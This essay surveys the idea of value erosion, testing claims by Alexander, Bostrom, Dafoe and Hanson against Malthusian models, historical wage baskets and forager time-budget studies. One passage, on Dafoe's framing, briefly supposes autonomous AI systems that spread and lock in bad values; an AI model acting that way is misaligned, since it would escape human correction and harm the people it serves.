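# Culture and leisure in forager and farming societies as a test of value erosion

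## The claim that competition strips away values, and how history can test it

Value erosion is the process by which competition removes things that people value for their own sake, because keeping those things makes it harder to survive, grow or gain power. Several writers on the long-term future consider it a serious danger. They worry that art, play, ritual, friendship and rest are luxuries, and that people who give them up will eventually outcompete people who do not.

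The claim is about the future, but it also implies something about the past. For nearly all of history most people were poor, and families, villages and states repeatedly displaced one another. If hardship and competition reduce life to work and reproduction, the lives of foragers (people who live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering) and peasant farmers should show it. The relevant evidence is their non-productive activity, meaning time or goods spent on things that do not directly yield food, shelter, defence or surviving children. A dance or a feast may still help the participants indirectly, and whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.

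### The island of rats

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the argument in a 2014 essay with a story about rats. A few rats land on an island full of edible plants. With food to spare, they lounge, eat and make art. Each has a dozen children, each child has a dozen more, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed. From then on, some of every new generation must die. One sect of rats gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Its members die a little less often than the others, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to bring art back goes extinct within a few generations.

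Art can die out in this story without any rat coming to value it less, because the artists leave fewer survivors. Alexander says a sect that kept to two offspring per couple, or that rationed the island's nuts, would die out in the same way, while a sect of cannibals might flourish. His general rule is that when a contest rewards one thing, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else, the other contestants must make the same sacrifice or disappear. Afterwards their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

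The island's rats are a Malthusian population, which grows when income per head rises and shrinks when it falls, so that income tends back to a fixed level. Alexander concedes that real evolution falls short of this ideal case. The size of the shortfall matters a great deal, as some simple arithmetic (not his) shows. Suppose that the artless sect starts as one rat in a hundred and that its members survive 1 per cent better per generation. The ratio of artless rats to artists then grows by 1 per cent per generation, and the sect needs about 460 generations to reach half the population. For human beings, at 25 years to a generation, that is more than 11,000 years, roughly as long as anyone has farmed. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 48 generations, or 1,200 years.

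The sect can also take over only if enough of its children stay. If more than about 9 per cent of each artless generation defected to the artists, and nobody moved the other way, the defections would cancel a 10 per cent advantage. So the conclusion depends on art bringing its makers no offsetting benefit, the young copying their parents, and the pressure lasting long enough.

### Work without end

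Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004), a philosopher then at Oxford, described where such pressure might take human beings. He called the scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He wrote that much of what gives life meaning lies in enjoying certain activities for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. People enjoy these things because the taste for them was adaptive for their ancestors, but it may not remain so. The fittest way of life in some later economy might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", with fully conscious workers toiling to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

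Rich countries today look far from any such pressure, but Bostrom describes how emulations could bring it back. An emulation (he says "upload") is a hypothetical working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer. Anyone with enough hardware could duplicate it. A copy would need no childhood, so a population of emulations might double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, and a scheme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Expansion into space would not help much, because even at the speed of light, the rate at which new resources come within reach grows only with the square of the time elapsed, whereas unchecked copying is exponential. Unless society limited reproduction, income per head would fall until emulations could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

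Bostrom does not claim that this will happen, but he wants to weaken the confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good. He also notes that people of the Pleistocene, long before farming, already did many of these "useless" things, which fits poorly with the case of the rats. One explanation is that dancing or finery works as a costly signal, a display that others believe because someone without the quality it advertises could not easily produce it, as with the peacock's tail. He doubts that signaling would protect such habits among emulations.

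So the historical record bears differently on the two versions. If poor foragers sang and danced, that fits Bostrom's version, because he thinks singing and dancing helped people compete at the time, and fears that they will stop helping. Alexander's version would have more trouble explaining it. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, quotes a passage in which Alexander calls the present a "dream time", unusually safe from competitive traps, and says this safety is why art, science, philosophy and love can flourish. Taken at face value, this implies that they flourished much less in the harder centuries before.

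The broad definition of value erosion comes from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). The political scientist Allan Dafoe began with a familiar problem in AI development, where rivals in a race cut corners on safety because safety work slows them down. He argued more generally that wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. He suggests that privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly may be at risk today, and in the long run he fears the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. In the present-day examples, nobody is close to starving, and a government or firm under pressure can decide to drop a value and carry on, so nobody has to die out for the value to be lost.

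In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) addresses the usual objection from history, that technology and competition have so far accompanied better lives. He replies that circumstances did not obviously improve after people took up farming in the Neolithic revolution, and that the gains of the past two centuries may have come from the rising value of human labour, which AI could reverse. This is a fair reply to someone who points to modern prosperity, but it does not address the separate objection that much of what people value survived thousands of years with little prosperity.

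### Hanson's reading of the past

The economist Robin Hanson is the writer most closely associated with this second objection. He accepts that emulations would probably be poor. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society of emulations, or "ems", most of whom can barely afford to exist while working hard for half or more of their waking hours. But they also have friends, lovers and intensely entertaining leisure, and being an em seems good to most of them.

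Hanson's confidence comes partly from precedent. He estimates that about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, compared with 50 to 100 billion in the farming era before that. Incomes stayed near subsistence among both foragers and farmers, so most people who have ever lived were poor. Yet foragers had music, dance, art, stories and gossip, and farmers had rituals that ranged from festivals to the proper way to greet someone on the road. Hanson writes that people who describe such lives as "horrific hells" are wrong, though he grants that it can be good to be rich.

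Hanson has complained that Alexander's essay expresses terror at what competition may do but offers no empirical or theoretical proof that it will do so. Competition has governed life on Earth for some four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. Hanson thinks that, on the whole, those creatures had lives worth living, including the hundred billion or so humans among them.

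The argument conflates how much art and leisure people have with whether their lives are worth living. A life with hardly any art or leisure might be worth living, and a people with splendid festivals might be miserable for the rest of the year. Historians can count feast days and hours of rest, but they cannot count worth in the same way. The economist Bryan Caplan pressed Hanson on the question of worth. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, he quotes a passage from Hanson's book that describes near-subsistence wages as historically "by far the usual case", and asks whether a middle-class parent would feel any better on hearing that their child was headed for the same fate as almost every animal that ever lived. Hanson replied that calling a fact worth remembering does not mean telling anyone to stop worrying. He has been less guarded elsewhere. In *On Clark And Caplan*, he expects near-subsistence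 consumption for most of humanity's descendants and thinks that this will mostly be a good thing. Caplan's objection is a good one against that kind of reassurance, but it does not help settle whether competition strips away art and leisure.

Hanson's own history gives some factual support to the claim that competition strips away values. According to *The Age of Em*, farmers had more material comforts than foragers but less leisure. They spent less time on music and art, and their work was harder and more tedious. They also lived more densely, fought better, and replaced foragers almost everywhere. The way of life that spread therefore had less of what Bostrom lists than the one it replaced. Alexander uses the spread of agriculture as an example of this.

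Hanson also doesn't promise that any particular value will last. He imagines descendants so used to communicating by text that music becomes a niche taste, and he finds that prospect tolerable. Dafoe cites the same em scenario as a case of value erosion and notes in a footnote that Hanson tends not to emphasise that aspect. Their disagreement is therefore partly about which losses would be bad, and evidence about foragers can't settle that question.

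### Poverty and competition are different causes

Poverty and competition are different things, though they arrive together on the island. Poverty means few resources per head. Competition here means that some families or groups replace others. This can happen within a group, when families with some trait leave more descendants than their neighbours, or between groups, when groups with the trait outgrow or displace the rest.

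Either cause can operate without the other. An isolated people might live on very little for centuries, but if its singers and non-singers raised the same number of children, nothing would select against song. Rich organisations can also compete fiercely, as in Dafoe's examples. Several of Alexander's other illustrations also involve comfortable competitors, such as parents who both take jobs to outbid other families for houses near good schools, or states that buy weapons because their neighbours have.

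Hanson, in *Dreamtime Drift*, lists low incomes and well-adapted behaviour as separate features of the distant past, but the two are connected because mistakes do more harm when people are poor. He describes wealth as a buffer that lets people live long and happily while acting on crazy beliefs. A rich household can spend a week carving masks without noticing the lost work, but if a household with an empty grain store does the same, a child might die. Poverty can therefore strengthen selection, but selection still requires some difference between families or groups.

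The two causes should also differ in how easily their effects can be reversed. A village that cancels its festival because the harvest failed can hold it again the next year. But if families with no interest in the festival have replaced those who kept it, a good harvest will not bring it back.

The word "subsistence" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to two levels of income. Subsistence income is the income at which births equal deaths. Bare-survival income buys only the food, fuel, clothing and shelter a person needs to stay alive and able to work. Subsistence income can be well above bare survival, for instance where disease keeps the death rate high, and the difference can pay for culture and leisure, such as drums and holidays, without any population growth.

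### What each view predicts

Strong erosion, the view that the rats are a fair model of people, makes predictions that a historian can check:

- At the limit there should be almost no non-productive activity. Time budgets, which are measured records of how people divide their hours among work, chores, rest and social life, should show little beyond work and the rest that work requires. Ceremonial spending, meaning the food, money or labour that people give to festivals, weddings, funerals, worship and monuments, should be close to nothing.
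- As a society approaches the limit, its arts, ceremonies and leisure should decline.
- Groups with less of these things should spread at the expense of groups with more.

The first prediction is the easiest to test and the most likely to fail. The last is the most important, because erosion could be well under way in a world still full of art. Evidence that a poor people danced at one point in time suggests that erosion had not finished, but shows little about whether dancing was in decline. A milder view holds that competition reduces such activity without eliminating it. This view needs only weaker forms of the second and third predictions.

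One rival explanation is that non-productive activity survives because it helps the people who practise it. Hanson suggests something similar, that art, music, dress and conversation among foragers served partly to show off ability, though the foragers sincerely believed they liked art for its own sake. If this is right, such activity should persist even at the limit, people should put more of it where an audience or ally will notice, and those who drop it, including the rats that gave up art, should do worse than those who keep it.

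This explanation needs evidence of a benefit other than the habit's survival, because a clever enough writer can invent a use for anything. People who argue that competition erodes values need the same kind of evidence. If they assume that every surviving festival must have been useful and so was never at risk, no surviving festival could count against their claim.

The other rival explanation is that the activity is a net disadvantage, and selection was too weak or too slow to remove it. Hanson also offers some support for this, arguing that the conditions of farming life changed faster than genes could adapt, and that industrial life changes faster than even culture can. If this explanation is right, families with less art should do slightly better than their neighbours, and art should shrink over long, unbroken periods of selection pressure. It should persist best where rivals are few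 or circumstances keep changing.

Both rival explanations predict songs and feasts among the poor, so the way to test them is to look at how people fared when they had less. The answer also affects how reassuring the past should be. A habit that survived because it was useful is safe while it stays useful, but one that survived only because selection was slow is at risk once selection speeds up. These tests are all weak unless the people studied really lived near the limit, since even Alexander's rats made art while the island had food to spare.

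## How close to bare survival foragers and farmers lived

Most foragers and farmers were poor, but a poor family may still be some way from the point where one more burden would cause deaths. Economists usually describe that limit with a model that goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population grows faster than the food supply until misery stops it. The modern version uses only two relationships and allows for more comfort than Malthus's reputation suggests.

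### The Malthusian model

Suppose that N people live off a fixed area of land. Each extra person adds to the harvest, but adds less than the one before, because newcomers have to farm worse soil or crowd onto the same fields. Income per head therefore falls as numbers rise:

y = A·N^(−α)

Here y is income per head, A stands for technology and the quality of the land, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly crowding reduces income. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the population halves income per head.

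The other relationship concerns births and deaths. When people are better off, they have more children and fewer of them die, so the birth rate b(y) rises with income and the death rate d(y) falls. Population grows at the rate b(y) − d(y). At some income, y*, births equal deaths and growth stops. This is subsistence income. Above it, numbers grow and income falls, and below it, numbers shrink and income recovers, so income tends towards y* from either side. Putting y* into the first equation gives the population at which everything settles:

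N* = (A/y*)^(1/α)

Better technology raises the population in this formula, but it does nothing to y*, which depends only on births and deaths.

If α = 0.5, y* = 1 and A = 10, the population is 100, because 10 divided by the square root of 100 is 1. If an invention then doubles A to 20, income per person at first rises to 2. But the population grows, and by the time it reaches 400, income per person is back to 1.

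How long the higher income lasts depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. Suppose that each year there are 30 + 10y births and 50 − 10y deaths for every 1,000 people, where y is income. These made-up rates balance at 40 when income is 1. After the invention, the population grows by 2 per cent a year at first, then more slowly as people become poorer. A century later there are about 266 people with an income of 1.23, and after two centuries about 348 with an income of 1.07. So several generations enjoy part of the gain before it disappears.

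### Why subsistence need not mean hunger

Anything besides income that affects births or deaths can change y*. Suppose a new disease kills another 10 people in every 1,000 each year. Births and deaths now balance at an income of 1.5. With A at 10, the land supports only 44 people instead of 100, and each person's income is 50% higher than before. Late marriage would also raise y* to 1.5 if it reduced births by 10 per 1,000 people at every level of income. Infanticide raises y* too, since fewer children grow up to share the land.

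The incomes are the same, but life expectancy differs greatly. In a population of constant size, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate, which comes to 25 years in the original example, 22 with the disease and about 29 with late marriage. A population can be well fed because many of its members die young or because they have few children, and in either case "subsistence" might include meat, beer and a fiddler at weddings.

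Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, build the same point into a model of family decisions. Parents spend a fixed fraction of their income, γ, on raising children and the rest on themselves. If each child costs ρ to raise, a parent with income y has γy/ρ surviving children. The model gives each child a single parent, so the population is steady when each parent has one surviving child, which happens at an income of ρ/γ. If a child costs 1 and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, the steady income is 4, which leaves parents 3 to spend on anything they like, including music.

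This model assumes that everyone has the same taste for children. If tastes differ, the rats' problem comes back. At an income of 4, a family that spends 30 per cent on children raises 1.2 children for every one that other families raise. If children inherit the taste, such families will eventually take over, and the steady income will fall from 4 to about 3.3. A family that spends 35 per cent can then displace them in the same way. Comforts that depend on people choosing small families can therefore erode unless custom or law holds everyone to the same restraint. Comforts that depend on disease are less vulnerable to this.

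### Evidence from farming societies

Ashraf and Galor tested the central prediction that better land and technology make a population larger but not richer. They compared the territories of present-day countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Dense populations may invent more, so Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that did not simply reflect population. They used the number of years since people in each territory took up farming, because places that started early tended to be more advanced later.

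The results fit the model well. In 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent higher population density but only 0.16 per cent higher income. Land that was 1 per cent more productive went with 0.58 per cent higher density and 0.04 per cent higher income. None of the income effects differed significantly from zero. By these estimates, a territory with twice as long a history of farming had about two and a half times as many people on the same land, with incomes perhaps 12 per cent higher.

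The evidence on income is much thinner than the evidence on population. Ashraf and Galor had densities for up to 147 countries but incomes for only 26 to 31, and the margin of error around that 12 per cent would allow a gain of about a third. The incomes are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled gaps by assuming that people long ago lived near subsistence, the test would be circular. He said he had not, and when Ashraf and Galor reweighted the countries to check, the effects were somewhat larger but still modest. Even if the figures are right, they show only that incomes differed little between advanced and backward places, not whether people were close to starving or fairly comfortable.

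The record for England is more detailed. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applies an equation of the same form as the one above to the years from 1250 to 1870, using the real wages of unskilled building workers in place of income per head. Repeated plagues, the worst of which was the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

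If the English had meanwhile learned to produce more from the same land and labour, wages would have been higher than before once the population returned to its old level. They were not, so Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600. They put it at about 2 per cent a decade from then until 1800. The wage figures come from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who in 2005 and 2007 had already used the relationship between wages and population, less formally, to date the start of growth. In Clark's own series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, and they trace part of the difference to an error in an earlier version of his series. The two series differ mostly after the Middle Ages. Neither shows any lasting improvement between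 1250 and 1600, and for those centuries England closely resembles the model.

But England's population recovered very slowly. In the made-up example, doubling everyone's income added about 20 percentage points to population growth per decade. For England, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate only 3 to 6 points. They calculate that after a plague the population took 116 or 354 years to recover half of its losses, depending on whether they allow for changes in the number of days people worked. Earlier studies of England found 107 and 431 years. About eleven generations of labourers were born between the Black Death and the time wages fell back to their 1300 level, and most of them earned more than labourers had before the plague.

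If population responds slowly to wages, even modest progress can also keep people above y* for as long as the progress lasts. For wages to stay level while productivity grows by 2 per cent a decade, population has to grow by about 4 per cent a decade, and people will have that many surviving children only if they are well enough off. On the baseline estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, steady progress at that rate would eventually raise wages to more than three times their level without growth. If population responds as strongly as in their other estimate, wages would be about 50 per cent higher than without growth. The baseline estimate of the population response is imprecise, and its margin of error includes no response at all. Bouscasse and colleagues think such slow adjustment could explain the "golden ages" of ancient Greece, Song China and Holland, when living standards seem to have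 stayed high for centuries before falling back.

### What a labourer's wage could buy

To measure how far wages were above bare survival, which wage trends alone do not show, historians need a standard that means the same thing everywhere. Most now use the welfare ratio, which Allen (2013) describes in *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice*. It is a man's yearly earnings, usually his daily wage times 250, divided by the yearly cost of keeping a family on a fixed basket of goods. At a ratio of 1, he can just afford the basket.

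Allen, an economic historian, uses two main baskets. The "respectability" basket is based on what labourers in southern England aspired to in the 1790s. The other, often called the bare-bones basket, gets nearly all its calories from the cheapest local grain. Allen calls it "subsistence", but it measures something close to bare survival, not y*. Both supply about 2,100 calories a day in the version below, and rent adds 5 per cent to the cost of each.

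| For one man for one year | Respectability basket | Bare-bones basket |
|---|---|---|
| Main staple | 182 kg of bread | 170 kg of oats |
| Beans and peas | 34 kg | 20 kg |
| Meat | 26 kg | 5 kg |
| Butter | 5.2 kg | 3 kg |
| Cheese | 5.2 kg | none |
| Eggs | 52 | none |
| Beer | 182 litres | none |
| Soap | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Cloth | 5 metres | 3 metres |
| Candles | 2.6 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Lamp oil | 2.6 litres | 1.3 litres |
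| Fuel | 5 million BTU | 2 million BTU |

In eighteenth-century London, a labourer's wage bought slightly more than the respectability basket and about four times the bare-bones one. Londoners bought bread, beef and beer rather than four times as much oatmeal. Workers in Florence and Vienna had lived equally well in the fifteenth century, but by the eighteenth their wages covered less than half of the respectability basket. Wages were similarly low in Delhi and Beijing. In all four cities, a man's earnings were by then just about enough to keep a family on the bare-bones basket.

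So some farming societies came very close to bare survival, at least for men at the bottom of the labour market. Neither basket includes weddings, funerals, tithes or feast days. A family with a ratio of exactly 1 and no other income could have paid for a wedding only by going short of food, clothing or fuel. If such families held weddings anyway, that would be much better evidence against strong erosion than a festival in fifteenth-century Florence.

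However, the ratios depend heavily on assumptions about how much food a family needs. The original baskets had 1,940 calories a day for each man, and Allen counted a family of four as three men. This gives 1,455 calories per person, about what the poorest tenth of Indians were eating in recent times. Allen later thought this was too little for a labourer, and recommended 2,100 calories for every member of the family. The change makes the basket about 40 per cent more expensive, so London's ratio of 4 falls to a little under 3 and a ratio of 1 falls to about 0.7. With the new basket, labourers' ratios in Asia and in central and southern Europe fell below 1 around the end of the eighteenth century.

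No family can live for long on less than it needs to survive, so Allen concludes that these men were either unmarried or had wives and children who also earned. That is surely right, but then a ratio near 1 does not prove that a family was near the limit, because the ratio counts only one man's wage. The wages also come mainly from building workers in cities, whereas most people in farming societies were peasants who grew much of their own food. *Prices wages and living standards in Spain in the modern era* cites objections to the baskets themselves from two other historians. Liu argues that the basket for China did not match what poor people there ate, and Kumon argues that any subsistence basket may be arbitrary. These problems make small differences between cities doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain away a gap as large as the one between London and Beijing.

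### Whether farmers ever reached the ceiling

Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, thinks people invoke Malthus far too quickly. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, he grants that the logic holds if the premises are true and time is unlimited, but farming societies had limited time. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the Eurasian steppe were still grazing land 150 years ago. Farm populations grew slowly, and something usually happened before they reached the most their land could support. It might be an invasion or a plague, or people might gain what Devereaux calls "headroom" from a new crop technique, more trade, more mills and draught animals, or rulers who took less. As evidence, he notes that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, without ever stalling.

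This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Malthusian model also predicts a rising population when technology improves slowly. Better technology raises the population ceiling, and the population grows to just below it. World population grew from about 4 million to 425 million between 7,000 and 500 years ago, which is only 0.07 per cent a year. If people everywhere responded to income as the English did, growth that slow would require incomes only about 8 to 27 per cent above y*. That margin is too small to put most people out of reach of the limit.

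Plagues and invasions support his argument better. If a disaster kills 30 per cent of a population once a century, the survivors must grow by about 0.36 per cent a year between disasters to replace the losses. With the English responses, that growth would require average incomes one and a half to three times what they would be without the disasters. In the model, recurring disasters work like the steady disease in the earlier example, except that the deaths come all at once. Devereaux adds that these disasters were only loosely connected with hunger. He doubts that the Black Death would have been much milder if Europe's population had been 10 or 15 per cent smaller.

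He also argues that crude Malthusian analysis misses differences in living standards because its one-good model lumps everything people consume into a single quantity. Two families may each eat 3,000 calories a day, one under a tiled roof with good pottery and water from an aqueduct, the other in a thatched mud hut with no pottery, and the model treats them as equally well off. Yet tiles and pots do little to raise births or prevent deaths, so people can have more of them without population growth cancelling the gain. Devereaux thinks late medieval peasants often owned more than Roman or early medieval ones, especially metal goods, even where wages measured in grain had not risen. He notes, however, that elites controlled much of any surplus and often spent it on war, monuments and their own luxuries.

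Devereaux is therefore right that a grain wage near bare survival is compatible with some material culture. But he gives no figures for how often farmers had income above subsistence, and the record differs greatly between places. English labourers had such income for most of the three centuries after the Black Death. Wages in eighteenth-century Vienna, Delhi and Beijing suggest that people there had little beyond subsistence.

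### The forager population paradox

Foragers left no wage records, so most evidence of how close they lived to bare survival comes from counts of births and deaths. Anthropologists who have studied foragers over the past century usually find populations growing much too fast for the growth to have lasted, a puzzle demographers call the forager population paradox. At 1 per cent a year, a group of 100 people would reach 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. *Homo sapiens* lived entirely by foraging for well over 100,000 years, yet probably numbered no more than 10 million by the end of that time.

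Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, looked for a way out using data from ten small societies, including five groups of hunter-gatherers. The annual growth rates of those five ranged widely:

- Ache (Paraguay): 2.6 per cent
- Hadza (Tanzania): 1.4 per cent
- Agta (Philippines): 0.5 per cent
- Hiwi (Venezuela): 0.4 per cent
- Ju/'hoansi (southern Africa): 0.2 per cent

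The Tsimane and Yanomamo of South America, who combine foraging with gardening, were growing by more than 3 per cent a year.

Fewer births or earlier deaths in the past could have stopped the growth, but the change would have to be large. Across all ten societies, women who lived through their childbearing years had six children on average, and life expectancy at birth was about 35 years. If death rates stayed the same, the average number of children would have to fall to 3.8, yet only seven of 75 small societies without modern birth control averaged fewer than four. With births unchanged, life expectancy would have to fall to about 21 years, and below 20 in the fastest-growing groups, which is lower than in any known human population. Random good and bad years would not be enough either, because most groups would need at least 20 times as much variation in birth and death rates as Gurven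 and Davison found between the ten societies.

That leaves catastrophes. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simplified form. A population that grows by 1.1 per cent a year, the average for the hunter-gatherers, and loses 30 per cent of its members in each crash will stay level in the long run if a crash comes about every 32 years. At the growth rate of the Ju/'hoansi, one every two centuries would do. Gurven and Davison's simulations work through the same problem by age, with shocks that arrive at random. In the worst crashes they tried, deaths among children rose fivefold for a year and deaths among adults twentyfold. With crashes that bad, these are the average intervals that would stop the growth:

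| Group | Years between the worst crashes |
|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi | 110 |
| Hiwi | 73 |
| Agta | 49 |
| Hadza | 13 |
| Ache | 7 |
| Tsimane | 4 |

Catastrophes alone could therefore account for the slow-growing groups but not the fast ones. Disasters every four or seven years would be part of ordinary life, and nobody has found a record of them. Gurven told UC Santa Barbara's news service that local people who know their history several generations back describe few such disasters. He and Davison favour a combination of catastrophes, lower fertility and higher mortality. If an average hunter-gatherer woman had five children instead of about six, and death rates were 20 per cent higher than those observed, the worst kind of crash would need to happen only once every 120 years. If death rates were 35 per cent higher, once every 850 years would be enough.

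Given the size of that jump, a small error in the ordinary birth and death rates assumed for people 50,000 years ago could change the estimate from frequent disasters to very rare ones. And the groups that anthropologists have studied may be poor guides to those rates. Colonial rule protected the Hadza from neighbouring herders, and the Ache numbers come from an unusual period of expansion into new territory. Outside contact has also tended to reduce warfare. On the other hand, measles and cholera mostly arrived with outsiders, so disease may have killed fewer foragers in the past. The best-documented population crashes may also be poor guides to life before contact. In the Amazon, epidemics that followed contact killed about 30 per cent of the affected populations on average within a few years, but these were new diseases among people with no immunity.

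The most serious gap for the question of value erosion is that the simulations have no limit on food or land, which Gurven and Davison acknowledge. They calculate how many deaths it would take to stop population growth, but not what caused those deaths. If the cause was epidemics or raids, foragers may seldom have come near the limit of their food supply. But they did reach that limit if the crashes were famines that struck when a group had outgrown its territory. Other models that include a food limit also produce booms and crashes, so we can't tell from that pattern alone which explanation is right.

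### Living with slack

In the Malthusian model, a growing population is by definition above subsistence income, y*. The Hadza and Ache populations were growing by 1.4 and 2.6 per cent a year when anthropologists recorded their births, so their songs and afternoons of rest are weak evidence about what people do at subsistence. They were not necessarily richer than their ancestors. If peace with the neighbours cut the death rate, y* fell, and the same income that had once kept numbers steady would now let them grow.

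The Ju/'hoansi and Hiwi are better cases, because births only slightly exceeded deaths. Even so, nearness to y* is a poor measure of hardship. Ju/'hoansi women had 4.3 children on average, and life expectancy was 34 years. Among the Agta, whose population was growing only a little faster, women had 6.9 children and life expectancy was 21 years. Both groups would have danced while living near subsistence as the model defines it, but many more of the Agta dancers would have lost most of their children.

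If crashes kept numbers down in the deeper past, many generations of foragers lived between crashes with more food or land per head than they needed to maintain their population. The art that such people left behind shows that humans make art when they have resources to spare, which is consistent even with the story of the rats. How much of the past was like this depends on the unknown interval between crashes and on how quickly people refilled the land. A population that lost 30 per cent of its members and then grew by 1 per cent a year would return to its old size in about 36 years. If the next crash was a century away, later generations would have faced the limit of what the land could support.

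Slack also does not end competition. In a growing population, a family that gives up ceremony and raises more children still outgrows its neighbours, even if nobody starves. A long history of population crashes could also have favoured habits that look wasteful in good years. Gurven and Davison speculate that it may have encouraged "costly status investments" that helped people through uncertain times. A household that had given generous feasts might have had more friends to turn to when food ran out. If so, households that gave no feasts would have been more likely to die out in bad years.

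The most informative evidence would therefore come from people with little to spare and from the worst years, when keeping a custom meant going without something else. In farming societies, labourers in eighteenth-century Delhi, Beijing and Vienna were closer to having so little than almost anyone in the ethnographies of foragers, at least judging by their wages, which would have bought little beyond grain, beans and a few metres of cloth.

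## How much time was left after work

A labourer whose wage bought little beyond grain and beans could still have had free evenings. Singing, gossip and sitting with a sick friend take time rather than goods, so we can't tell how much of them people gave up from the food and cloth they could buy. If erosion is strong, people near the limit should have no free hours, or only as many as the body needs to recover for more work. Anthropologists can check this by watching how foragers spend their days. Historians of Europe have to infer it from wages, calendars and court records, and they agree much less than anthropologists do.

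### The original affluent society

Until the 1960s, it was usually assumed that people with simple tools worked almost constantly to survive. The anthropologist Richard Lee challenged this view by recording how long the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa (then usually called the !Kung) spent getting food. His counts and a study from Arnhem Land in northern Australia put the time at about fifteen to twenty hours a week, according to the summary in *original affluent society* (kellychang2713, 2022).

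Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, used these figures at a conference in 1966 to argue that hunter-gatherers were "the original affluent society". His essay, which appears in Autonomies' *against labour against capital the original affluent society* (2016), says people can satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little". He thought foragers had taken the second way, while industrial societies try the first and their wants keep growing.

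If Sahlins was right, the foragers he described are strong evidence against the story of the rats. They had most of the week free but did not use it to gather more food and raise more children, and no harder-working group had replaced them.

But Lee had counted only the time spent getting food, on the grounds that this was what survival required. The Ju/'hoansi relied heavily on mongongo nuts, which they had to carry home and crack. When Lee added processing and cooking, the totals came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. That is about as long as a modern full-time job, but it includes cooking, which modern workers do outside their job hours. With eight hours' sleep a night, it leaves around 70 waking hours a week. Because the Ju/'hoansi population was barely growing, this is a better test than the same figure would be for the Ache.

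In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, David Kaplan questioned how hard foragers worked, how well they ate, and what "work" and "leisure" mean in such a society. The last question matters most here. Someone who stays in camp through a hot afternoon may be enjoying the company, but he may also be hungry and tired, or know that another walk wouldn't bring in enough to be worth the effort. Heavy rain can keep hunters at home whether they want to rest or not.

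Free time is evidence against value erosion only if people could have turned some of it into food, shelter or surviving children. If another hour's work would produce nothing, a person who spends that hour singing loses no food. Selection would then not favor working instead, and the free time could persist even under strong erosion.

### Better counts

Most later researchers used spot checks. An observer visits at a set or random time and writes down what each person is doing, so the people studied don't have to remember what they did or time it. If a woman is working during 60 of 100 visits spread evenly over the day, she probably works for about 60 per cent of it.

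*Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) combines 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small societies, which included foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. Anthropologists collected the observations between 1972 and 1987 by visiting people at random times over a year or two in each place. Bhui and colleagues counted housework, childcare, cooking and toolmaking as work. By that definition, men who did no work for the market worked about 45 hours a week, and women about 53. The observers did not watch at night, so they might have missed another three or four hours.

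*The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* is a 2021 study by Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues of how much time and energy people spend to feed themselves. They used about 64,000 observations of 314 Hadza adults in 16 camps in Tanzania. These observations missed what people did outside camp, so researchers also followed 41 of them on foraging trips. Others wore a portable breathing apparatus while they dug, chopped or climbed, which allowed the team to calculate the energy each task used. The team also had similar records for the Tsimane gardeners of Bolivia and published figures for other societies.

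Hadza men spent about 50 hours a week on subsistence and women about 40. Among other foragers, men averaged about 33 hours and women about 28. These totals include eating, which few people would call work, and leave out childcare.

In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues studied a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom had begun to do farm work. In 2014 they recorded, four times a day, what everyone in ten camps was doing. Adults spent 29 per cent of daylight on work outside the camp, 24 per cent on chores and 12 per cent on childcare. The other 35 per cent was leisure, which meant socialising, playing, resting or sleeping.

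| Study | What counts as work | Men, hours a week | Women, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Ju/'hoansi | Getting, processing and cooking food | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Kraft and colleagues, Hadza | Getting, processing and eating food, with tools, water and firewood | about 50 | about 40 |
| Kraft and colleagues, other foragers | As for the Hadza | about 33 | about 28 |
| Bhui and colleagues, non-market work in eight societies | Food, housework, childcare and making things | about 45 | about 53 |
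| Dyble and colleagues, Agta | Work outside camp, chores and childcare, in a 12-hour day | about 56 | about 54 |

The hours in the last row were converted from shares of daylight. The women's hours depend especially on whether childcare counts as work. No row supports Sahlins's figure, but none shows people doing nothing but work. The Agta, for example, had about four hours of leisure in every 12 hours of daylight, plus their evenings.

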